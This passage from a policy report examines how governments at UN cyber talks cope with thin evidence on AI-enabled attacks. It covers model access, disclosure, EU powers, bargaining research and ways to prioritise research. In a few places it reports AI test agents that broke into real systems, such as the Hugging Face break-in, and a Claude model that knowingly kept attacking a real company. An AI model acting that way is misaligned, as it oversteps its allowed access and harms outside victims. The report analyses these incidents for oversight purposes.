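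Such standards would have been useful in July, when Albania told the plenary that it had recorded more than 17 million attempted attacks in 2026 and confirmed nine of them as incidents. Two countries facing the same threat could therefore report figures that differ by a factor of almost two million if one counted attempts and the other counted confirmed incidents. Australia reported more than 84,700 cybercrime reports in a year, and Germany cited an industry estimate of about $230 billion in annual damage. None of these figures separates attacks that used AI from those that did not.

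Some delegates presented contested claims as settled. The EU said that attackers were using new AI models to exploit flaws almost as soon as they were discovered. This may be true of individual cases, but VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026 show no rise in the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication. Japan said that attackers hold an overwhelming advantage, though research on the offence-defence balance suggests that which side has the advantage depends heavily on how quickly defenders install patches.

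At the roundtable, Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an association of security practitioners, cited the break-in at Hugging Face as a sign that malicious attackers were now using AI agents to automate attacks. This was a reasonable reading of what Hugging Face had published, but it soon proved wrong when OpenAI revealed, during the plenary week, that the agents were its own. The break-in was still relevant to delegates as an argument for rules on testing, though not as evidence of misuse. The transcripts do not show whether the break-in changed any government's position.

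### What held up the talks

The Mechanism's first dispute, which better data on AI would not have settled, was over who would run its two thematic groups. These groups are supposed to turn general debate into recommendations. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports that an organisational meeting before the plenary ended without agreement on the agenda or the appointments. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, chose co-facilitators from Egypt, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Australia. According to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*, the EU, Japan, Egypt, Senegal and many others supported her approach. Russia, supported by Iran, China, Belarus, Nicaragua and Cuba, objected that states had to approve the appointments.

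Procedure can still affect what evidence delegates hear. Egypt told the plenary that discussing threats without a pool of suitable experts would be "a waste of time". China wanted states to agree on topics and then invite experts on them, instead of letting experts say what to discuss. China's order has some merit, because many of the experts work for companies that sell AI or security products. But governments that do not know where AI is changing attacks may choose the wrong topics and then invite experts who cannot correct the mistake.

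States also block organisations for political reasons. Estonia, with the EU's backing, objected to the Russian security firm Positive Technologies, which it accused of supporting Russian cyber operations. Italy said Russia had objected to four organisations whose advice Italy had used. At the roundtable, a representative of FIRST, the association of incident-response teams, complained that states had kept out quite a few leading cyber security organisations. These exclusions are the best-documented link between the procedural disputes and missing evidence, since some of the excluded organisations collect attack data that diplomats lack.

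Even those who get into the room have little time to speak. At one point in the second meeting, 40 delegations were waiting to speak on threats with 75 minutes left, which allowed less than two minutes each. Persi Paoli thought that even ideal rules for outside participation would not solve the problem, because the Mechanism meets for only about ten days a year. He urged governments to draw on outside knowledge at home before they come to New York.

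States did argue openly about evidence when the question was who had carried out past attacks. France said that Russia's security service had attacked it for more than ten years. Russia replied that its accusers had provided no evidence, publicly or privately, while France and Germany insisted that they had used the proper channels. The dispute was not about AI, but it suggests how states might respond to a finding about AI. Anthropic attributed the 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group without publishing the evidence for that link. A government that relied on Anthropic's account at the Mechanism would have to defend claims about both who was responsible and what the AI did, and most of the evidence for both would belong to a private company.

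Kiribati came closest to asking governments to wait for evidence. It wanted them to put the existing norms into practice first and take up new questions later, on the basis of "evidence rather than assertion". Iran also wanted to deal with known threats before new ones, but its complaint was that earlier UN texts had left out threats it had raised. The thematic groups hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Launch of Global Mechanism on ICTs for International Security* (2026). Several governments want them to begin with ransomware or the protection of hospitals, and AI might come up as part of those familiar problems.

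### Who can examine the models

Governments negotiate with very unequal knowledge of what AI can do. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) describes most of them as doubly exposed, because they face threats from foreign technology and depend on its developers to understand those threats. Access to the strongest models has improved, but mainly for a small number of national bodies and approved evaluators.

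| Who | What they can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Their own models without safeguards, test records and users' requests | They may not look for problems |
| US agencies | Dozens of leading models, some in classified settings | They keep some results secret |
| The UK's AISI | Leading models, in some tests without safeguards | Outsiders cannot rerun its private tests |
| European Commission | General-purpose models, under legal powers | Lawyers dispute whether the powers cover research |
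| Independent researchers | Open-weight models, and closed models on developers' terms | Developers can withdraw access |
| Most other governments | Published results and whatever developers choose to share | They can check very little |

To check AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, another government would need AISI's test network and a version of the model without safeguards, and it cannot buy either. Access to these is a bigger obstacle than money, because repeating AISI's 12 runs would cost about $2,000 in computing, at a median of $168 a run.

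US testing has become more secretive. The Paris Peace Forum reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, measures the cyber abilities of leading models. The government shares the findings only when it considers this appropriate. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a hostile state could learn from a detailed result which model to steal and how to use it. But if a US negotiator said that secret tests justified a restriction, other governments would have to take that claim on trust.

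Publishing part of a result can reduce this problem. AISI disclosed how often the Astra models took over its hardest range, how long they needed and what was unrealistic about the test, but kept the network private. The US could similarly announce, without revealing the attack, that a model had passed a defined threshold. Other governments would still have to trust the measurement, but they could debate the threshold.

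Restricted-access programmes create a further inequality. A company that gets early access to a strong cyber model can repair its software and learn directly what the model can do, while outsiders get neither benefit. The roundtable's host, from the Paris Peace Forum, noted that companies and governments often cite misuse to justify such restrictions. A country without access cannot check that justification. The restriction may deprive the country of a useful defence for little gain if misuse is rare, or protect its hospitals too if misuse is common.

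Governments without access to frontier models also worry about losing the AI systems they already have. Chappaz warned that someone else can unilaterally switch off an AI system from one hour to the next, even when hospitals and schools depend on it. In its plenary statement, France described two divides, one in access to frontier models and the other in the ability to assess the risks independently. Giving a country access would not necessarily give it that ability, since a ministry might use a model every day without having anyone who can test whether it would help an attacker.

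Developing countries mostly asked for practical help. The African Group proposed a UN fund and a fellowship programme for cyber security. Nauru, which got its first international submarine cable last year, wanted shared assessments in plain terms and early warnings that reach small administrations. This help would be useful whether or not an attack involves AI, so governments could provide it without first resolving the disputes about AI.

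The large powers also offer help of their own. The US told the plenary that American companies could help fill gaps in other countries' cyber security. On 17 July, China launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 member countries and headquarters in Shanghai, according to Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026). As a result, countries may get their evidence about AI from whichever power supplies their technology, though nobody has documented this yet. They might then arrive at the UN with different accounts of the same models.

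Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face suggested open models as a partial remedy. In Jernite's view, developers get much of their power from being the only ones who can tell governments what their models do. An open, well-documented model would let academics everywhere investigate for themselves, even if it were six months behind the best closed ones. Researchers could use it to understand how such systems work in general, but not to find out whether a new closed model had made a sudden jump, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did. Criminals could use the open model too. Jernite acknowledged that Hugging Face has an interest in promoting open models because its business depends on them.

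Jernite also told delegates that people had broadly reproduced Mythos's findings with models small enough to run on a phone. No controlled test has yet settled that claim, and few governments could run one themselves. A diplomat who accepted the claim would conclude that restricting Mythos achieves little, while Anthropic's account would lead to the opposite conclusion.

Singapore's representative put more weight on working with companies than on regulation alone. After the release of Mythos, Singapore's cyber security agency wrote to company boards that security was their responsibility, not just their technical staff's. A government can send such a letter without access to any model. The representative also suggested asking what each of the norms agreed in 2015 means when AI is a tool, a target or a threat.

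### When disclosure itself carries risk

More openness is not always safer. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and patient records secret. The companies had told the US government about weaknesses they had found. The NSA wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

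In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders cannot judge this without details that might help attackers.

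A hospital's log-in program usually has one supplier, which can patch a flaw before anyone publishes it. A weakness in a cryptographic method can be harder to fix because products in many countries may rely on the method, and replacing it everywhere can take years. Telling every government about the weakness would help them prepare but greatly increase the chance of a leak. That risk is smaller if only the US is told, but one state then has an advantage. The NSA both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, so other governments have reason to wonder how it would use a weakness they do not know about.

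The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She points out that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause mostly takes time away from defenders if another developer will find the same weakness within months, but secrecy gives them time to replace the method if rediscovery would take years. The right policy therefore depends on how quickly others are likely to find the weakness, which is very hard to estimate.

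The Global Mechanism has a norm on responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities, and Persi Paoli asked in July how AI was changing the context for it. Costa Rica called at the plenary for responsible disclosure of both capabilities and vulnerabilities. Neither addressed a question raised by the cryptography findings: whom should a company tell when a weakness affects almost every country and the company's own government wants to control the information?

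### What the EU can compel

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may soon use these powers. It plans to open formal investigations as early as December into Anthropic and OpenAI, whose test agents had hacked real systems, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from 4 December. The Next Web writes in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that the Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they test and contain their models.

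Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts such tests beyond the Commission's reach. An unreleased research model carried out much of the break-in at Hugging Face. Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached the public in July. If the exemption covers everything a developer does with a model before release, the Commission might be able to examine GPT-5.6 Sol but not the more important research model. A government that wanted to prevent similar accidents would need powers that apply from the testing stage.

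An investigation could produce evidence that no UN forum can obtain, such as how many of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs had an open internet connection. Other countries would benefit only if the Commission published it. But large fines could discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to search its old records, and a company that expects an investigation may search less thoroughly. The Commission could reduce this risk by being more lenient with companies that report their own incidents than with those that conceal them. There is no evidence yet of how developers will respond.

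### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

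The words "where appropriate" leave open who decides when a model needs outside testing and whether the testers get a version without safeguards. A model that refuses to attack a network can take it over once its safeguards are removed. OpenAI and Anthropic already let AISI test some of their models, so they might be able to keep the promise without changing anything. A more demanding promise would specify which models need testing, who may test them and what the testers may publish.

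The promise of alerts would have had mixed results in the summer of 2026. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in about a day after discovering it, so it could have met even a strict deadline that ran from discovery. But the break-in had happened more than a week before the announcement, and Anthropic found its own first incidents months after they happened. A deadline alone would not have led to earlier alerts in either case, because developers would also have had to check their test records regularly.

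It is also unclear what counts as a serious incident. A definition based on damage might leave out the incident in which the Claude model knowingly carried on attacking a real company, while one based on the model's behaviour would include it. For governments trying to anticipate larger accidents, the behaviour may matter more than the damage.

The signatories may have chosen vague terms because, as the Paris Peace Forum notes, no common standard defines adequate evidence of a model's cyber abilities. But companies may also have resisted precise obligations that they understood well, or governments may have wanted more signatures. The published commitments are consistent with all three explanations. Earlier drafts, or accounts from several negotiators, could help distinguish between them.

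### A deadline of one year

When the Scientific Panel launched its report in July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. On 23 November, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), he gave countries a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He was therefore asking governments to negotiate while much of the evidence was still missing.

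The UN's calendar leaves little time for this. The Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, and the Global Mechanism holds one plenary a year. At the growth rate AISI estimated, the task horizon of leading models will be almost six times as long by the deadline. A framework that named particular models or test scores would be out of date before it took effect, so negotiators would do better to agree on who tests new models and what happens when one crosses a threshold.

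Independent oversight would also require access to the models. None of the three UN bodies can make a developer provide it, and the Scientific Panel's task is to assess evidence, not to inspect companies. Governments would have to give a new or existing body the power to require access, or let it rely on results from institutions that already have access, such as AISI and the European Commission. The second option would be quicker, but countries such as Algeria would still depend on tests they cannot check.

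## Whether uncertainty itself prevents agreement

Bargaining theory, laboratory experiments and two older negotiations suggest that better evidence about AI-driven cyber risk could make it easier for governments to agree, depending on what they do not know.

### How missing evidence can block a deal

Governments that disagree about the size of a problem may also disagree about whether a remedy is worth its cost. Suppose two countries could share the cost of a $100 million programme to repair the software their hospitals use. If each expects to save $40 million, they will not go ahead, even if each would actually save $80 million. Better evidence would lead them to agree. But if each expected to save $80 million and would actually save $40 million, better evidence would rightly stop them from agreeing.

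Ignorance alone does not explain why governments fail to pool what they know. Writing about war in 1995, the political scientist James Fearon pointed out, in a passage quoted on adambrown.info, that leaders have reasons to share private information if it could reveal a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Part of his explanation for why they fail to do so is that they also have reasons to misstate it, because a state that seems stronger or more determined can get better terms.

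The same problem could arise with AI. A government with secret test results might exaggerate a foreign model's danger to win support for restricting it, or play down the danger of a model made at home. Other governments know this, so they may discount the results even when they are accurate. More tests by the same government would not help much, but tests by an institute that all of them trust might.

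Fearon's other explanation is that states sometimes cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain. This is a serious problem for any promise not to use AI to attack foreign hospitals. If investigators detect one breach in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the attacker's gain to deter attacks. To prove a breach, investigators would also need to establish who carried out the attack and that the attacker used AI.

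Some governments may cite uncertainty only because they dislike a policy. Calling for more research takes little effort and sounds responsible. Outsiders can't easily tell a sincere request from a pretext, but they could ask the government what result would change its mind and record the answer before the research begins. If the government has no answer, or asks for stronger evidence once the result arrives, its real objection is probably something else.

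### Paying to avoid a catastrophe

The best experimental evidence comes from research on climate change. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied whether groups of people would pay to avoid a shared loss. Cooperation collapsed when people were uncertain about the threshold, the amount the group had to pay to avoid the loss, but uncertainty about the size of the loss had no effect.

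A follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty about a tipping point it takes to prevent collective action. In Magdeburg, Germany, 500 students played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. They could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

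Some groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips. For the others, a computer drew the number afterwards from a range centred on 150. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

When the threshold is exactly 150, the group can reach it if everyone buys ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. A student who then holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, net of the lost €0.05, but loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip raises the chance of success by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, so an expensive chip costs the buyer more than it returns, even though the group would gain €2 from it.

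In general, buying the expensive chips makes sense for each student, provided the others do their share, if the width of the range $R$ satisfies

$$R \le \frac{X}{c - b} = \frac{15}{1 - 0.05} \approx 15.8$$

where $X$ is the loss, $c$ is the price of a chip and $b$ is what the chip pays back to its buyer. Cooperation should therefore survive a range of 10 chips and fail at a range of 20, which is roughly what happened:

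| Chips needed | Value to the buyer of a lower risk, per chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 condition each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss.

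Uncertainty about the damage does not weaken the incentive in this way. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, a student who holds back the last necessary chip still saves €0.95 and loses at least €10. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* says that when the threshold is known, "nature herself enforces an agreement".

Uncertainty about a threshold does less to prevent cooperation when people can respond to each other over time. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people played a similar game in groups of six over ten rounds. Groups that knew the threshold, meaning the total they had to contribute, had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe on average, compared with 42% for groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through,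 some groups learned that the range was narrower. Cutting its width by 70% did not help. Cutting it by 90% raised contributions to about the level of the groups that knew the threshold. The groups given this narrower range had a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but with only ten groups in each condition, luck could explain the improvement over 42%.

Even complete certainty may not be enough if cooperation is expensive. Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports a later experiment with 750 people. Every group that knew the threshold reached it when this took half of the group's money, but only 64% did when it took three-quarters.

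These results do not transfer directly to AI. Nobody has shown that cyber harm has a tipping point beyond which damage jumps for every country. If harm grows gradually, each government may prefer to let others pay for prevention, even if it understands the harm well. Governments also keep more of the benefit of their own spending than the students did, since a country that patches its hospitals' computers mainly protects its own patients.

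The experiments suggest that moderately better evidence may not change how governments behave. The choice of baseline alone can change an estimate of AI's cyber harm about thirtyfold. A study that halved this uncertainty would be valuable for other purposes, but it might not increase cooperation.

Negotiators can also draw a precise line themselves, such as a test result above which a model needs outside evaluation. Everyone would know where the line is, but crossing it would not automatically cause damage, so somebody would have to enforce it. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, which used trade restrictions for enforcement.

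### When not knowing helps

Uncertainty can also make agreement easier. *Political leadership and regime formation* (Young, 1991) describes a "veil of uncertainty", an idea from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. Negotiators are behind this veil when they find it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time. A government that cannot tell whether a rule will help or hurt it has a reason to favor terms it could accept either way.

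For example, governments could require a developer whose test agents break into a foreign system to tell the victim within a day. Any country with AI developers could be the source of such a break-in, and any country could be the victim, so most would have something to gain from the rule. By contrast, China can easily predict that a ban on powerful open-weight models would hurt Chinese developers, who publish many of the best ones. Young's argument therefore suggests that governments are more likely to agree on general procedures than on restrictions on particular kinds of model.

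Better evidence could make it harder to agree even on procedures. If an inquiry found that one country's developers caused nine in ten accidental break-ins, that country's government would have a new reason to oppose strict reporting rules. Negotiators may do better to settle such rules before anyone knows which country they will burden most.

Young's argument is compatible with Barrett and Dannenberg's experimental results because it concerns a different kind of uncertainty. The students in the experiment did not know how much effort would be enough, but they knew that each of them would lose the same amount if they failed. The negotiators Young describes do not know who will win or lose.

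### Nuclear tests and earthquakes

Governments can sometimes reach agreement by leaving out what they cannot check. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* recounts how experts from East and West met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to discuss how to detect secret nuclear tests. They agreed that tests in the atmosphere were easy to detect. But according to Console's *The GSE Story*, the only available signals from tests deep underground were seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

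The experts estimated that between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would look just like a five-kiloton underground explosion. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, they expected that inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each suspicious event. They based their estimates on measurements of a single underground explosion, a small US test in 1957. Data from further US tests in late 1958 suggested that detection would be harder than they had thought, so better evidence at first made agreement more difficult.

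In 1963 the US, the Soviet Union and the UK banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Time's *Seismology* says underground tests were left out because the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory and experts considered remote monitoring unreliable. The US had meanwhile begun a large seismic research programme called Vela Uniform. According to *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban*, this work provided the technical basis for all US test-ban negotiations.

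By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as negotiators had wanted in 1963. The nuclear powers still carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the treaty, and countries did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996. That ban is not yet in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the US and China, have not done so. Doubts about monitoring help explain why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, but they are a poor explanation for most of the delay that followed. Governments also wanted to keep developing and testing their weapons.

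### Acid rain

European governments began with much weaker commitments when they signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979. Sweden and Norway blamed sulphur from other countries' power stations for acid rain that was killing fish in their lakes. The convention required no specific cuts in emissions, but it supported a shared monitoring programme in which stations across Europe measured pollution and scientists estimated how much of each country's sulphur landed in the others.

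In 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions or the flow of sulphur across their borders by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Together, they cut emissions by more than half. Britain, which had called for more research, stayed out in 1985 but signed a stricter agreement in 1994.

Shared monitoring gave governments a common set of facts, but it does not fully explain the cuts. Some countries would have reduced their emissions anyway. France, for instance, was already replacing oil-fired power stations with nuclear ones. West Germany changed its position in 1982, after damage found in its own forests persuaded the government that cuts were in its interest. Young, in *The politics of international regime formation*, observes that acid rain was easier to address in Europe than in North America because some countries, such as West Germany, were both major polluters and major victims.

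The convention also gave governments a forum for acting on new evidence as it arrived. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zurn, 1995) argues that an initially weak agreement is likely to encourage learning and lead to new rules if it includes a strong procedure for revising its terms. A cyber agreement could start with a common definition of an AI-related incident and a shared reporting form, then add obligations as governments learn which ones would help.

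### What is different about cyber attacks

Unlike sulphur pollution, criminals can respond to being watched. If investigators publish the traces they use to recognise AI-written code, attackers can remove those traces. Countries that secretly test nuclear weapons also have reasons to hide, but a large underground explosion shakes the ground far beyond the test site, whereas an open-weight model running on a private computer gives off no signal that can be detected from a distance.

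Cyber evidence is also more sensitive than air quality measurements, which a government can publish without giving much away. Details of an intrusion may reveal that a hospital still has an unpatched flaw, or that an intelligence agency has been watching the attackers' server. The attackers would then abandon the server, and the agency would lose its source. Governments could share some warnings without these details, but other countries would find those warnings harder to check.

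A third difference is how quickly the evidence goes out of date. Countries took six years to get from the air pollution convention to agreed cuts, and Levy and colleagues note that international agreements often take two decades or more. Test results for a particular AI model would be obsolete long before an agreement was reached, though evidence about how quickly hospitals install patches should stay useful for longer.

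### Conflicting interests

Some states may understand AI's effects well and still not want limits. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* argues that international efforts will have little impact while the main AI cyber powers are unwilling to accept meaningful constraints on their capabilities. It reports that in the UN's previous cyber talks, the EU and several developing countries wanted to prioritize new AI threats, while the US and Israel opposed detailed work on them, arguing that it was outside the mandate.

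The history of the test ban supports this argument, as does the Global Mechanism's July plenary, where neither the US nor Russia used evidence about AI as the basis for its position on a treaty. Better evidence could even make agreement harder, because a state that learned how much AI helps its spies might become less willing to give up using it for spying.

This is a strong objection to the hope that research will produce a binding treaty among rival powers, but a much weaker one to measures that do not need every power's consent. A group of countries could require outside testing of any model sold in their markets, and shared evidence would help them decide which models to test. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, note that most experts see small-group and global agreements as compatible, and that a joint US-China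 announcement on cutting emissions was widely seen as an attempt to spur on other countries. But a small group could not stop criminals from using open-weight models published elsewhere.

Sharing information about incidents does not require a treaty either. The Paris Peace Forum wants structured cross-border reporting on how attackers use AI and with what impact. A warning about a new ransomware method could protect hospitals in two countries whose governments disagree about almost everything else, as long as it did not expose a secret source. A country can also act on evidence of its own slow patching without negotiating with anyone.

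### Officials in a simulated crisis

Officials can find it hard to act on incomplete evidence even when they are not bargaining with a rival state. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND's European branch developed with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a wave of AI-enabled cyber attacks.

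In the first round, criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had received public money and political support. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the government could no longer contain the problem by pressuring FlowGPT's developer.

Participants had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They could not assess the model's risks themselves and had to rely on the developer, which had reasons to understate them. They also did not know how exposed their critical infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. International negotiations moved too slowly to help.

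Better evidence would have solved only some of these problems. To act against FlowGPT's developer, the cabinet had to admit its own failure and accept the economic cost of harming a company it had supported. Participants also debated whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. That choice depends partly on facts, such as whether the same criminals are attacking both sides, but also on how much a government fears helping a rival.

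The exercises involved at most 60 officials, all from allied countries, so they provide little evidence about how rival states would bargain. The scenario also assumed that criminals were using AI, which might be one of the main things in doubt in a real crisis.

Shamir and colleagues report that participants wanted governments to agree on crisis thresholds in advance, review their cyber defences and build their own capacity to test models. Participants found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings. They also saw public funding and government contracts as a way to obtain more information from developers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier RAND exercises in which participants similarly prioritised rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan. A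 government could start on all of these measures before knowing how much AI adds to the threat.

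## Which research would reduce uncertainty most

Research helps a government most when the result could change what the government does. A study may answer an important question about AI and still not help an official who would choose the same policy whatever it found. Economists measure this as the value of information, the amount by which they expect research to improve a decision.

### What a study is worth

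Suppose a government is considering restricting access to the strongest cyber models, at a cost of 40 units. The restriction would prevent 100 units of harm if AI gives attackers high uplift, and none if uplift is low. Officials think the two cases are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| What officials do | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | Half of 100, minus 40 | 10 |
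| Wait for a study that is right 80% of the time | Half of (80% of 100, minus 40) | 20 |
| Decide with perfect knowledge | Half of (100 minus 40) | 30 |

Officials act if the study reports high uplift, which happens half the time. If it reports low uplift, they do nothing, because the remaining 20% chance of high uplift means that acting would avert losses of only 20 on average and cost 40. Deciding after the study is therefore worth 10 more on average than acting now without it, so the government should pay up to 10 for the study. No research on this question can add more than 20.

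If the restriction costs only 5, the same study adds nothing, because officials would act whatever it found. Even after a report of low uplift, acting would avert 20 on average. The study also adds nothing if the restriction costs 90, because even a report of high uplift wouldn't justify it. It can change the decision only if the cost is between 20 and 80, and it is worth most at 50, where the arguments for and against acting are evenly balanced.

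The study's effect also depends on what officials believed beforehand. Officials who were 90% sure that uplift is high would still put the chance at 69% after the study reported that it is low. If acting had a cost of 40, they would act anyway.

So far, the example assumes that the study is instant. Suppose instead that the restriction averts harm evenly over five years, so each year of waiting loses a fifth of the benefit. If $q$ is how often the study is right and $B$ is the harm that the restriction can still avert when the results arrive, waiting is worth

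$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(qB - 40)$$

If a study takes a year, $B$ falls to 80 and waiting for the results is worth 12, only 2 more than acting now. If it takes 15 months, waiting is worth no more than acting now. A study that is right 80% of the time and takes six months is worth 16, while one that is right 90% of the time and takes two years is worth 7, which is less than acting now. When a risk is changing fast, a quick study can therefore be worth more than a slower, more accurate one.

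Governments can avoid much of this loss if they can reverse a measure. If the restriction costs 8 a year instead of 40 up front, officials can impose it now, run the study for a year and drop the restriction if the study shows low uplift. This option is worth 18, almost as much as having the study's result immediately. A restriction with an end date and a planned study is therefore often better than simply acting or waiting.

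### Six programmes compared

The table ranks six research programmes by how likely their results are to change an expensive decision while there is still time to act. The ranking is a judgement. The times and costs are rough estimates, and the costs assume that a specialist is paid $1,500 a day.

| Programme | Question | First results | Cost | Who must cooperate | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
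| 1. Repair speed and defender benefit | Do defenders fix flaws in time, and what helps them? | 3 to 6 months | $2 million | Software maintainers, hospitals | Outsiders cannot see inside networks |
| 2. Ranges with live defenders | Can AI agents beat people who fight back? | 6 to 9 months | $2 million | AI developers, security teams | Defenders know that an attack is coming |
| 3. Forensic study of randomly chosen incidents | How often does AI matter in real attacks? | 12 to 18 months | $3 million | Victims, investigators, police | Records are missing |
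| 4. Common AI-involvement field in incident reports | Where do investigators find AI? | 12 months | Under $1 million | National agencies, security firms | People record guesses as facts |
| 5. Uplift trials repeated for each model generation | Who gains from AI, and how much? | 6 to 9 months, then weeks per model | $1 million | AI developers, about 400 participants | Volunteers differ from criminals |
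| 6. Linked developer and victim records | Which misuse led to harm? | 18 to 24 months | $5 million | Competing developers, security firms, victims | Leaks and false matches |

Governments need not start the programmes in this order. The reporting field ranks fourth because its results alone would rarely change a decision, but it should start early because it is cheap and the forensic study depends on it.

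### Repair speed and live defence

Researchers could measure repair speed by taking a random sample of newly found flaws and following each one until the maker releases a patch and users install it. They can often tell over the internet which version of a log-in program an organisation is running, so they could measure installation without relying on the organisation's word. But they would need a hospital's help to check machines deep inside its network.

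This programme ranks first because its results could reverse a policy on access to strong models. In the simple search model, more searching always helps attackers if defenders fix less than half of what they find, and the patch rate for Project Glasswing was 12%. If a broader sample showed that defenders fix 60% of serious flaws before anyone exploits them, giving more organisations access to strong models might make hospitals safer. At 12%, wider access might mainly increase the number of known but unrepaired flaws.

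Researchers could also test whether a paid engineer speeds up repairs. They could offer one to some open-source projects, chosen by lottery, and compare those projects' repair rates with the rest. Detecting a rise in the repair rate from 12% to 30% would take about 80 projects in each group. Providing an engineer to each of 80 projects for ten days would cost $1.2 million. Maintainers might pick the easiest repairs first, so the researchers should give more weight to severe flaws in widely used programs.

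Researchers would test agents on cyber ranges against no defenders, ordinary security staff and an expert team, then compare the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run takes 15.4 hours, so a live team would have to defend the network for about two working days per run. Staffing twenty runs against each kind of team, with four defenders at a time, would cost $480,000. The rest of the budget would mostly pay for building the network.

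Recruiting the defenders would be harder than paying them. A team that has seen the attack will recognise it the next time, so each run needs a new team or a substantially different network. Defenders who know that an attack is coming will also watch more closely than a hospital's staff would on a normal night. Researchers could hide the attack in ten days of routine work, but that would multiply the staff cost by five.

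Different results could support different policies. If agents took over 90% of undefended networks but only 10% of those defended by ordinary staff, paying for night-time monitoring at small hospitals might achieve more than restricting models. Testing the best open-weight model on the same networks would show how much a restriction on closed models could achieve. If both kinds of model beat ordinary staff equally often, criminals who could not use the closed model would have a good substitute.

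### Finding AI in real incidents

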